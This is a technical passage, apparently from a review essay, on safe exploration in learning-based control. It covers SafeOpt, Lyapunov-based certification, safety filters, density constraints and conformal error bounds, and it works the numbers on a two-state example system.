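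Wibowo and colleagues restate a formula for the ratio of a trajectory's probability in training to its probability in the real environment. At each step, the ratio is the product of a factor for the model's error and a factor for the difference between policies. A trust region controls the policy factor, but if the simulator is wrong, the model factor can be far from 1 even when the policy doesn't change.

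A common reply is to train on many simulators with randomly varied masses, friction and delays. This helps if the real plant lies within the range of variation. In the two-state example, varying the entries of $A$ and $B$ would never produce the quadratic term. Varying that term's coefficient would help, but only if the engineer had thought to include the term. Physics engines use much better equations than a fitted linear model, but they are also incomplete. For example, the engine behind *CRAX* doesn't yet support some kinds of rigid-body collision that its slower predecessor can handle.

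Simulation can therefore supply a good initial controller and reveal failures that its equations capture. The first run on hardware still exposes the policy to new dynamics, so limits on policy change become useful again from that point. Guided policy search suits this stage because it needs so few trials. *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015) runs each linear controller on the robot before updating it, so the new data come from real contacts and friction, and any failure also happens on the robot.

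## Moving only where model-error bounds prove it safe

Researchers who work with error bounds argue that distance from the data matters only because of the uncertainty it creates, whereas trust regions and penalties on distribution shift treat distance itself as the danger. The system can enter a region that no experiment has reached if an engineer can prove the model is accurate there, but even a short move beyond the data may be unsafe if the model's error could be large.

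In the two-state system, for example, the omitted term $x_2^2/9$ doesn't involve $x_1$, so the linear model is equally accurate at every value of $x_1$. Yet most of the covariance distance between the initial controller and the dangerous redesign came from the smaller variance of $x_1$. An error bound that grows with $|x_2|$ would instead restrict $x_2$, the variable that causes the model error.

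The engineer bounds the model's error and uses the bound to compute a safe set, which contains the states or controller settings that satisfy the constraints for every error within the bound. Experiments stay inside this set, and their data tighten the bound, so the safe set grows as the cycle repeats. These methods are meant to satisfy the constraints throughout learning, usually with a stated probability, whereas constrained policy optimisation limits expected harm.

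### A safe set that grows

Suppose the engineer of the two-state system suspects a quadratic term in $x_2$ and adds it to the fit. The system runs away when $x_1$ exceeds a threshold that is inversely proportional to the size of that term's coefficient, so an upper limit on the coefficient's size gives a lower limit on the threshold. With the first 500 samples, the standard error of the coefficient is about 0.18. If the estimate equals the true value of 0.11, an interval of two standard errors on either side reaches up to 0.47.

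The engineer might then run a gain only if the threshold lies at least six standard deviations of $x_1$ from zero, even at the upper end of the interval. The table gives that distance for the five gains that led from the initial controller to the dangerous redesign.

| Own arithmetic: gain | Coefficient 0.47 (first data) | Coefficient 0.25 (after 2,000 steps at the second gain) | True coefficient |
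|---|---|---|---|
| $[-0.2, -9.0]$ | 35 | 65 | 148 |
| $[-0.25, -6.2]$ | 12 | 23 | 52 |
| $[-0.35, -4.0]$ | 3.6 | 6.6 | 15 |
| $[-0.4, -2.7]$ | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| $[-0.50, -2.03]$ | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

With the first data, the test based on model-error bounds allows a move only as far as $[-0.25, -6.2]$. After 2,000 steps there, $[-0.35, -4.0]$ passes. Reaching $[-0.4, -2.7]$ would take about 38,000 more steps (own calculation). The final redesign fails even with the true coefficient, so more data would not make it pass. The test based on the linear stability margin had allowed all of these moves.

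Schneider's 1996 paper, *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, already used model uncertainty to limit exploration in this way. He had in mind a production line that runs conservatively, so its data cover only a small region. Its managers can't risk losing much output while the controller learns. His model predicts a distribution for the next state, which is wider where data are scarce. The algorithm chooses the inputs with the lowest expected cost over that distribution, so it avoids regions where a disaster is possible.

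Schneider tested the cautious planner on a simulated cart that had to travel 17 units without dropping the pole balanced on it. A linear quadratic regulator failed, and so did a nonlinear planner that ignored model error. The cautious planner finished at a cost of 12,393 in its first trial, 7,114 in its second and 6,270 in its third, and it never dropped the pole, which carried a penalty of a million. These results do not prove the method safe, because its calculation treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although Schneider points out that they are highly correlated. Over ten steps, fully correlated errors add up to about three times as much as independent ones (own calculation).

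### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

The engineer in the table had to guess the form of the missing term. A Gaussian process avoids this by putting a probability distribution over whole functions. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(a,a')$, the covariance between the function's values at $a$ and $a'$. It usually shrinks as the two points move apart, over a distance set by a number called the lengthscale. After noisy measurements $y$ at several points, the prediction at a new point $a$ has mean and variance

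$$\mu(a) = \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad s^2(a) = k(a,a) - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

$\mathbf{K}$ contains the covariances among the measured points, $\mathbf{k}$ contains the covariances between those points and $a$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The confidence interval is $\mu(a) \pm \beta s(a)$, where a larger $\beta$ gives a wider, more cautious interval.

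With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, noise standard deviation 0.1, a single measurement of 1.0 and $\beta = 2$, the lower confidence bound at the measured point is 0.79. At a point whose correlation with it is 0.9, the posterior mean is 0.89, but the posterior standard deviation $s$ is 0.44, so the lower bound is almost zero. For the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation falls to 0.9 just under half a lengthscale away (own calculations). If values above zero are safe, the measurement certifies points up to that distance as safe.

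### SafeOpt's expansion rule

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies such bounds to controller settings instead of states. Each experiment runs one setting $a$, for example a pair of gains, and returns a noisy measurement of a safety function $g(a)$. The setting is safe if $g(a) \ge 0$. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $g$ can change per unit of distance between settings. If $l(a)$ is the lower confidence bound at a setting already in the safe set, SafeOpt adds every setting $a'$ with

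$$l(a) - L\,\|a-a'\| \ge 0.$$

If the lower bound on $g$ is 0.6 at a tested setting and the Lipschitz constant is 2, $g$ can't fall to zero within a distance of 0.3, so the rule certifies every setting within 0.3. If a test at the edge of this region gives a lower bound of 0.4, the safe set extends another 0.2 from there. Near the true boundary, the lower bounds approach zero, so expansion stops.

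SafeOpt considers only the safe settings that might be the best or that might enlarge the safe set if the result turned out well, and it tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Early experiments therefore tend to be at the edge of the safe set, and later ones at the most promising settings.

The accompanying theorem states that, if its assumptions hold, all experiments are safe with the chosen probability and the algorithm eventually finds nearly the best setting it can reach safely. With 1,000 reachable settings, noise of 0.1 and a required accuracy of 0.1, the bound on the number of experiments this takes exceeds 170,000 for the version with several constraints (own calculation). The algorithm is therefore practical only if it needs far fewer experiments than the bound allows.

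### Thirty experiments with a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) first applied SafeOpt to controller tuning. It dropped the Lipschitz constant, which would have needed tuning too, and certified a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound exceeded the safety threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several safety functions separate from performance and tested it on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0.

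In one test the drone had to move sideways by one metre, and the algorithm tuned the two gains of a linear position controller. Each gain could lie between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive values certain to cause a crash. The initial gains of −0.4 and −0.4 were stable but performed poorly. Each experiment lasted five seconds, and the safety limit ruled out controllers much worse than the initial one. (As printed, the formula demands a 5% improvement and would exclude the initial controller itself, so the intended threshold presumably lay slightly below its performance.)

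After 30 experiments the algorithm had found gains that produced a fast, smooth response, and none of the settings it tested had fallen below the threshold. Choosing the next setting took less than a second on a laptop, and no one had to intervene. In a second test, with a nonlinear controller, the same search without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe setting, which supports the claim that the constraint prevented failures.

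The 30 experiments without a violation are weaker evidence for the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical value may be too conservative to be practical. This choice roughly bounds the chance of failure in each experiment, not over the whole series. If all 30 settings had lain at the edge of the certified set, with independent Gaussian errors, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50% (own calculation). Most of them lay well inside the set, which is probably why no violation occurred.

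A five-second test is also poor at detecting slow or rare failures. For the two-state system, the measured cost would change gradually as the gain moved towards the dangerous redesign, then jump when a run diverged. A Gaussian process fitted to the gradual part would not predict the jump.

### The constant behind the guarantee

The theoretical value of $\beta$ contains a number that engineers rarely know:

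$$\beta = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information the measurements could supply about the function. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the chosen kernel. This space contains weighted sums of kernels centred at different points, and the norm grows with a function's height and roughness. For a squared-exponential kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1, any function that falls from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 2.3 if it falls over one lengthscale, or at least 20 if it falls over a tenth of a lengthscale (own calculations).

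*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody knows how to derive such a bound in practice. The mathematics of the norm is well understood, but according to the paper there is no known practically relevant case of anyone deriving a concrete value of $B$ from realistic prior knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers therefore can't yet guarantee the safety of SafeOpt, or of related algorithms that rely on this bound, on a real system. It cites numerical experiments in which invalid bounds led to significant safety violations.

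This objection is serious because the algorithm cannot detect the error. It computes a 95% confidence interval whether $B$ is right or wrong. A wrong Lipschitz constant also goes undetected. In the earlier example, if the engineer sets $L$ to 1 when the true value is 2, the rule certifies settings up to 0.6 away, where the safety function could be as low as −0.6.

Both papers propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), whose safe set requires only a limit $E$ on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant $L$, so safety no longer depends on the Gaussian process. With $E = 0.1$, a measurement of 0.7 guarantees a true value of at least 0.6, and with $L = 2$ the certified distance is again 0.3. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues, however, that both constants are unknown in practice and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard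 as estimating the norm.

The alternative is to estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a guess that is too high makes the search overly cautious and one that is too low may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further and proves that the whole algorithm is safe when it deliberately overestimates the norm from data. But measurements alone can't supply an upper bound. Exact measurements give only a lower bound, which is the norm of the smoothest function that fits them. The true function may have a larger norm because of a narrow dip between two tested settings. Any estimate therefore needs a further assumption about how typical the function is.

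The same difficulty appears with unknown dynamics. Chakrabarty, Jha and Wang (2019), in *Data-Driven Control Policies for Partially Known Systems via Kernelized Lipschitz Learning*, estimate the Lipschitz constant of an unmodeled nonlinearity from archived data. They compute the slope between every pair of data points and keep the steepest for each point. These slopes all underestimate the constant, so the method fits a probability density to them, estimates its upper end, and adds a margin computed by resampling. Under their assumptions, the result is at least as large as the true constant with high probability if there are enough data.

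However, the data must be well spread over all admissible states and inputs, and an engineer does not have such data before exploring. In the first 500 samples of the two-state system, $|x_2|$ rarely exceeds 1, so the slopes of the omitted term reach only about 0.22, while the true constant over the range up to 3 is 0.67. Noise can instead make the estimate far too large. Two samples whose $x_2$ values differ by 0.01 can easily show an apparent slope of 90 because the noise in $x_1$ differs between them (own calculations). The system that Chakrabarty and colleagues analyse has no noise.

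Engineers could use conformal prediction, which derives error bounds from past prediction errors and requires no smoothness constant, but its standard form assumes that new data resemble the old.

### Certifying states instead of settings

SafeOpt checks the safety of whole experiments and resets the system between them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) certify individual states in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They enlarge the region of attraction, a set of states that the closed-loop system never leaves once inside and from which it eventually returns to its target. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had shown how to learn such a region by experiment for a system with an approximate model. The 2017 method also changes the controller.

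The proof relies on a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, much like stored energy. If $v$ falls at every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$, those states form a region of attraction. The real next state is uncertain, so Berkenkamp and colleagues model the dynamics as a known part plus a Gaussian process for the error, and require a fall even in the worst case within the confidence interval. They check this on a grid of states:

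$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\, s(x,u) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

$L_v$ converts uncertainty about the next state into uncertainty about $v$. The last term is a margin for states between grid points, where $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. Suppose $v(x) = 4$ at some state, the predicted next value is 3.2, and the grid margin is 0.2. If the uncertainty about $v$ is 0.5, the worst case is 3.7, which is below the required $4 - 0.2 = 3.8$, so the state passes. An uncertainty of 0.7 would raise the worst case to 3.9, and the state would fail. One such failure stops the certified region from extending to $v = 4$ in any direction.

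The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Improve the controller on the current model, with a penalty for states where $v$ might not fall.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid state with $v(x) \le c$ passes the test.
3. Inside this region, find the state and input about which the model is most uncertain, among those whose next state certainly stays inside.
4. Drive the system there, apply the input, return under the current controller, and update the model.

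The input in step 3 may differ from the controller's choice, which is safe because the next state still lies in the region from which the controller can recover. Under further assumptions, including a known RKHS bound, an idealised version of the algorithm provably explores as far as any method limited to the same Lyapunov function could, up to a chosen accuracy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 data points, the certified region under a neural-network controller was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning. As with the quadrotor, they fixed $\beta$ at 2, so the model-error bounds hold with high probability at each state separately, but not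 at every state simultaneously.

The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, with noise only in the measurements, so it doesn't cover the Gaussian disturbances of the two-state system.

### Covering the nonlinearity with a Taylor remainder

A linear model of a smooth system keeps only the linear terms of its Taylor expansion around an equilibrium, and the omitted terms form the remainder. Guo, De Persis and Tesi (2024), in *Data-Driven Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems via Taylor's Expansion*, treat the remainder as a disturbance of limited size. They run a short experiment close to the equilibrium, where the remainder is small, and compute an ellipsoid containing every linear model consistent with the data and the assumed limit on the remainder. They then look for a single gain that stabilises all these models.

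This alone proves only that the real system is stable close enough to the equilibrium. To find out how close, they assume a constant $L_i$ that limits how fast the slopes of the dynamics change. For a system with $n$ states and $m$ inputs, the remainder in the $i$-th equation then satisfies

$$|R_i(x,u)| \le \frac{\sqrt{n+m}\,L_i}{2}\,\|(x,u)\|^2.$$

A computer can check whether a Lyapunov function decreases for every remainder within this limit. In their simulated pendulum example, ten samples over half a second were enough to design a stabilising controller. The experiment began at 0.01 radians, and the certified region includes starting at rest from angles up to 0.12 radians, or about 7° (own calculation). The guarantee extends to states well away from the starting point because the constant limits how much the dynamics can change there.

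The engineer has to supply that constant. Guo and colleagues argued from physics that one of the two equations was linear, and used an overestimate of the constant for the other. To bound the remainder during the experiment, they doubled its largest true value, which they knew from the simulator. They left out noise and disturbances, but their approach can include them if the engineer knows a limit on their size.

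The bound can also be very loose. For the two-state system, the exact constant in the $x_1$ equation is $2/9$, which limits the remainder to $0.19\,\|(x,u)\|^2$. Under the initial controller, $\|(x,u)\|^2$ averages about 18, mostly from $x_1$ and the input, so the bound averages 3.5. The true remainder averages 0.012, about 300 times less (own calculations). An engineer who knew that only $x_2$ affects the remainder could avoid nearly all of this gap.

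### Securing a way back

A controller can also explore beyond a certified region if it can always return. *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's earlier method, in which the controller searches at every step for a backup, a short manoeuvre that leads close to a state it has already visited. The controller applies a proposed input only if it finds a backup that could follow it. The method requires a model with guaranteed limits on its error, but not a safe controller designed in advance.

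The return matters because a system can enter a state where failure is unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. Mannucci and colleagues call these lead-to-fatal states. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. It may need 12.5 metres to stop, so if its sensor detects walls only 10 metres ahead, it may hit one. A drone that stays below 8.9 metres per second can always stop within sensor range (own calculations).

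Backups have to be short because the range of predicted states widens over time. An uncertainty of ±1 metre per second squared in acceleration becomes ±0.5 metres in position after one second and ±8 metres after four. The newer method reduces computation by replacing the search with a precomputed graph. It divides the state space into tiles and links each tile to all those that an input might lead to. The controller picks the input with the best safety score, based either on the warnings received so far or on how well it has explored the tiles ahead. Mannucci and colleagues applied the method in simulation to a quadrotor's navigation and an aircraft's elevator.

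Having visited a nearby state before doesn't prove that the system can stay safe from there. Learning model predictive control, developed by Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli, solves this problem for repeated tasks, such as laps of a race track. The controller stores every state from earlier successful runs, along with the objective value for the rest of the run from that state. In the next run, it plans a few steps ahead and requires the last planned state to be one of the stored ones.

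From a stored state, the controller can complete the task by repeating the inputs from the earlier run, so a safe continuation always exists. If the last lap took 13 steps between two points on the track and the controller finds a way to cover the same stretch in 10, the new lap can be at least three steps shorter. Only the end of each plan has to lie in the old data, so the states in between may be entirely new. A penalty on distance from the data would discourage these intermediate states as well.

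With an exact model and no disturbances, the cost provably never rises from one run to the next. If the model is wrong, the system may miss the stored state, and the inputs recorded from there are no longer guaranteed to work. Robust versions restore the guarantee by bounding the model error and keeping a margin around the plan.

### Safety filters

A safety filter overrides the learning controller only when it can't verify that a proposed input is safe. Filters based on reachability compute in advance all states from which some control strategy can keep satisfying the constraints under the worst allowed disturbance. The learner can apply any input inside this set, and the filter takes over at the boundary. Computing the set requires solving a partial differential equation. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) note that the guarantees depend on this solution, which in practice is approximate.

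Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger proposed a predictive safety filter that runs online. At every step, it searches for the input closest to the proposed one that still allows a short plan to reach a known safe set. If it finds none, it continues with the backup plan from the previous step.

Suppose the drone is 14 metres from a known wall at 10 metres per second, and the learner proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. Afterwards the drone would be 12.99 metres from the wall and might need 13.26 metres to stop, so the filter reduces the acceleration to 1.9 metres per second squared. If the engineer had assumed that the brakes always deliver 6 metres per second squared, the filter would have calculated a stopping distance of 8.8 metres and allowed the proposed acceleration (own calculations). A filter is only as reliable as its error bound, but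 the same bound protects any learning algorithm used with the filter.

### Many dimensions and separate safe regions

Checking safety on a grid becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 checks. A quadrotor has 12, covering its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, and would need $10^{24}$ checks. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary. SafeOpt avoided the problem on the quadrotor by searching over two controller gains, but a search over ten gains would face it again. Methods that plan one trajectory at a time, such as learning model predictive control and predictive safety filters, don't need a grid over all states.

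SafeOpt also can't reach every safe setting. Suppose settings from 0 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2 are safe, and the best is at 1.8. If SafeOpt starts at 0.5, its lower bounds on safety fall to zero near 1, and no rule based on smoothness can certify any setting beyond the gap. Part of a connected safe region can also be out of reach if the safety margin on the way there is too small. If the safety function drops to 0.02 along the only route and SafeOpt can estimate it only to within 0.05, SafeOpt can't expand past that point. In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best setting that is safely reachable from the start.

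The engineer can supply a safe starting point in each region only if they know the regions exist. *GoSafe* (2021), by Dominik Baumann and colleagues, offers an alternative. Its algorithm sometimes tries a setting outside the certified region and monitors the state during the experiment. If the state approaches the edge of the states known to be safe, a backup controller takes over. The algorithm can find separate safe regions this way, provided that failures develop slowly enough for the backup controller to prevent them.

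Recent theorems extend the exploration guarantee to more general nonlinear systems. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2025), Manish Prajapat and colleagues consider a system that must discover constraints in its surroundings, such as obstacles. They prove that their method stays safe with high probability and completes its exploration after a finite number of measurements. They also demonstrate a predictive-control version on a simulated car. *ActSafe* (2025), by Yarden As and colleagues, addresses unknown dynamics. Its planner uses optimistic predictions of the dynamics to find useful experiments and pessimistic ones to check the constraints. Under regularity assumptions, it provably respects the constraints during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

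These results answer the complaint that provably safe methods may never learn enough. But they still depend on assumptions about how smooth the unknown functions are, so the criticism of SafeOpt's constants applies to them too.

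## Does closeness to past data prevent dangerous excursions?

Data-conforming control asks much less of the engineer than a bound on model error. It needs only data from a working controller and a penalty weight. Whether that is enough depends on what "close to the data" means, because the phrase can stand for three different claims:

- Over time, the new controller's states and inputs resemble the recorded ones on average.
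- Every run stays in regions that the data cover well.
- Every run respects the system's constraints.

A penalty on the predicted state-input distribution addresses only the average. What the engineer usually wants is for every run to respect the constraints.

### Why resemblance on average is not enough

Suppose the new controller reproduces the old distribution exactly, and the 500 recorded points and all new steps are independent draws from it. By any measure of how extreme a point is, such as $|x_2|$ in the two-state system, a new step and the 500 recorded points are all equally likely to be the most extreme, so the new step exceeds every recorded point with probability 1/501. In 2,000 new steps, this happens about four times on average (2000/501), and the chance that it happens at least once is 80%. No penalty on distribution shift can lower these figures, because there is no shift.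 The count changes in a real loop because successive states are correlated. For $x_1$, which drifts slowly, it rises to several dozen steps, bunched into a few excursions (own estimate).

A small shift in the distribution can also make rare events much more frequent. If the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is at most 0.01, an event that occurred at 0.1% of the old steps can occur at up to 0.8% of the new ones (own calculation).

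Going beyond the range of past data is dangerous only if there is a hazard outside it. The omitted term $x_2^2/9$ grows gradually, so a slightly larger $x_2$ produces a slightly larger model error. A mechanical stop or a relief valve acts abruptly, without a gradual increase in error beforehand. Suppose the two-state system has a stop at $|x_2| = 1.2$. In about 87% of cases, the system would not touch the stop during the first 500 samples. The table shows how often it would reach the stop under several controllers, computed from the linear part of the system.

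| Own arithmetic: controller | Standard deviation of $x_2$ | Expected steps beyond ±1.2 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| State penalty, weight 1,000 | 0.40 | 5 |
| State penalty, weight 20 | 0.50 | 31 |
| No penalty | 0.65 | 130 |

The strongest penalty keeps the spread of $x_2$ within about a fifth of its old value, but the system reaches the stop eight times as often.

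A steady-state covariance also doesn't describe how the system behaves before it reaches steady state, such as during start-up. If an operator starts the two-state system at $x_1 = 12$ and $x_2 = 0$, the initial controller brings it back, but the unpenalised redesign lets it run away even without noise. Switching controllers also creates a transient, because $x_1$ still has the wider spread it had under the initial controller. At the moment of the switch, the chance that $x_1$ is already above the redesign's runaway threshold of 9.2 is therefore 0.12%, compared with 0.006% in the redesign's own steady state (own calculations).

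### What closeness does limit

The same table also contains evidence for staying close to past data. The strongest penalty cuts the expected number of steps beyond the stop from 130 to 5, although the design used no information about the stop. It would also typically reduce the largest $|x_2|$ in 2,000 independent Gaussian steps from about 2.3 to about 1.4 (own calculation). In the simulations by Ramadan and colleagues, the share of stable runs with the smooth nonlinearity also rose, from 23.4% to 98.5%.

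Closeness may also leave time to notice a problem. Starting from $x_1 = 12$, the unpenalised redesign takes about 70 steps to drive $x_1$ past 50, and $x_1$ stays below 16 for the first 40. Switching back to the initial controller at any point before then would rescue the system, because that controller can recover from values of $x_1$ up to about 449 (own calculations). An alarm and a fallback would therefore protect against this runaway.

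This argument is strong when failures develop slowly and the plant has a working fallback, but weak when a stop would break on first contact. In both cases, staying close to past data lowers the probability of harm, but the engineer can't calculate by how much without knowing what lies outside that data.

### Staying in dense regions indefinitely

One way to strengthen the closeness requirement is to apply it to the whole future of a run. In *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), Kang, Gradu and colleagues start from the observation that a state and input well represented in the data can lead to states from which every continuation is poorly represented. A controller that checks data density only over its next few steps can end up in such a state.

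Their proof uses a walk along the integers that starts at 0, with a reward for moving right. Suppose the controller plans ten steps ahead. In the data, each step from 0 out to −10 or 10 has probability 1/22. At position −10 the data contain one input, staying put, also with probability 1/22. At position 10 they contain a hundred different inputs, each with probability 1/2200. The ten-step plan to the right uses only common steps, so the controller starts moving right. From position 1 onwards the data contain no step back, so the controller ends up at position 10, where every input is rare, even though it has an exact model and knows the data distribution exactly. A longer plan would avoid this trap, but for any planning horizon there is a data set with a trap just beyond it.

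A Lyapunov density model gives each state and input the value

$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;\big[-\log P(x_t,u_t)\big],$$

where $P$ is the density of the data. The maximum picks out the most poorly recorded moment of a future run, and the minimum chooses the later inputs that make this moment as well recorded as possible. If $G \le -\log c$ now, some sequence of inputs keeps the density at $c$ or above for all later time. In the walk, $G$ is high for the first step to the right, so the controller goes left and stays at −10.

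The first data set strongly affects where the system can stay close to past data. Kang and colleagues computed $G$ for a linear system that spirals outwards without control. With recorded inputs that were random and centred on zero, the system could remain in the densest region only very near the origin, but with data from a noisy stabilising controller, it could remain in most of that region. This supports the requirement in data-conforming control that the initial controller be locally stabilising.

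Kang and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the density $P$ and another to estimate $G$. Training repeatedly sets $G$ at each recorded point to the larger of $-\log P$ at that point and $\gamma$ times the lowest $G$ available at the next state, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma$ below 1, the guarantee weakens over time. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and an initial density of 1%, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about three in a million, even if the networks are exact (own calculation). Choosing a new input at each step renews the guarantee.

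Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: controlling a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood glucose. The data sets contained between 1 million and 8.5 million recorded steps. A predictive controller planned with a model learned from the same data, under one of four conditions: no constraint, a limit on data density, a limit on disagreement among several models, or a limit on $G$. With the best threshold for each method, the limit on $G$ gave the highest reward in all three tasks. The hopping robot fell over when the threshold was loose, hopped to its goal at a medium setting, and stood still when the threshold was strict.

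These results are weaker evidence about safety than about performance. Kang and colleagues used failures, such as falls, as a proxy for leaving the region covered by the data. For the hopper and the lander, they also assigned low density to recorded points where a run had ended early, regardless of the density network's estimate. This gave the model direct information about which states were harmful. These labels don't explain the whole advantage, since the method also did best on blood glucose, where it had no such labels.

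This method does not guarantee that every run respects the constraints. The theorem assumes a deterministic system, so it does not apply to the two-state system, which has Gaussian noise. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learned model can be inaccurate even where data are dense. A region of dense data could also include the stop if the recorded runs sometimes struck it.

### When a safety margin changes the controller

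Conformal prediction bounds the model's error directly, using the same ranking argument that gave four unprecedented steps. Suppose an experimenter runs 99 trials under one controller from randomly chosen starting states and records the largest model error in each. The largest error in the next trial under the same controller is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it stays below the 90th smallest recorded value with probability 90%.

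The trials must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026) use this assumption in *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* to bound closed-loop tracking error, and they test their method on a flapping-wing drone. Redesigning the controller breaks the assumption, because the new controller produces different trajectories and therefore different errors.

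Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show that this can go badly wrong. They use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each moment, the controller changes a preferred input as little as it can while keeping $h$ from falling too fast, even if the model is off by up to a margin $r$. The engineer sets $r$ from the recorded errors, but changing $r$ changes the controller, which changes the errors that $r$ has to cover.

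In their example, the model is $\dot x = u$ and the real system is $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so the model has the direction of the input's effect wrong. The state $x$ must not fall below zero. The trials start between 0 and 1 and apply a constant input of −0.3, which raises $x$, so every trial is safe. For runs of two time units, the 90% error bound is 1.34. Using this bound as a safety margin, the new controller applies positive inputs to push $x$ away from zero. On the real system these inputs lower $x$, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.63 time units. The controller would have been safe without the margin (own calculations).

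Keeping the new controller close to the data would have prevented this failure. The trials contain only the input −0.3, while the new controller starts with inputs between 0.84 and 1.34. Any penalty for departing from the joint distribution of states and inputs in the data would have been very large. An error bound derived from data therefore does not remove the need to account for distribution shift.

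### A budget for distribution shift

To carry a bound from one controller to the next, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the change. They assume known Lipschitz constants for the real dynamics, the model and the controller. Two runs from the same starting state, one under each controller, can then separate only so far. The largest model error changes by at most $\kappa$ times the change in the margin. If $r_j$ is the present margin and $q_j$ the error bound measured under it, the next margin is the smallest $r$ with

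$$r \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r - r_j|.$$

For example, with $\kappa = 0.3$, a present margin of 2.75 and a measured bound of 2.30, the next margin is 2.40. The extra 0.10 allows for the change of controller. The theorem then guarantees, before the new controller has run, that a trial will respect the constraints with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Because there is a small chance that the calibration trials were misleading, the method uses a higher rank than ordinary conformal prediction. With 200 trials and the settings of the maze simulation, it takes the 198th smallest error rather than the 181st (own calculation).

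The difficulty lies in $\kappa$, because the bound on trajectory sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the run. If every Lipschitz constant is 1, a change of controller can alter the error by up to 7 times the size of the change after one time unit, and by up to 22,000 times after five. For the maze, where runs last 12 seconds, the formula would make $\kappa$ at least several hundred (own calculations). Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set it to 0.3. They let the engineer estimate the sensitivity from data instead of using the formula. This is reasonable because the formula describes the worst case, in which trajectories separate as fast as possible, while feedback usually makes them converge, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

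They tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a controller had to stabilise an inverted pendulum using a cubic model. In the second, a point had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles while an unmodeled effect rotated its motion near each one. In the table of final results, "coverage" is the share of trials in which the model error stayed within the margin, and the target was 90%.

| Method | Pendulum: coverage | Pendulum: stable | Maze: margin | Maze: coverage | Maze: safe |
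|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 36% | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Margin measured once | 98% | 100% | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Measured again each round, no allowance | 99% | 100% | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Measured again, with allowance | 100% | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

In the maze, the margin measured once was clearly out of date, and only the method with an allowance met the coverage target. Yet none of the three methods with a margin had a collision. The barrier condition is designed for an error in the worst direction, so an error larger than the margin doesn't necessarily cause a collision. These simulations support the claim about the error bound, but they don't show that the allowance prevented any collisions.

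An allowance for distribution shift can also make a controller less conservative, as in the third simulation, where a quadcopter flies between columns. A large margin made the quadcopter brake sharply, which increased the model error that the margin was supposed to cover. With a margin of 0.671, measured once, the quadcopter tried to pass between the columns and got stuck. Repeated measurement with the allowance reduced the margin until the quadcopter could get through while keeping the required distance.

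### Planning outside the training data

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let a robot temporarily leave the region its data covers. Their controller predicts a region of possible model errors for each planned state and input, and calculates how far those errors could push the robot off its plan. It then tightens the constraints by that amount, so the robot stays farther from obstacles where the model is less certain.

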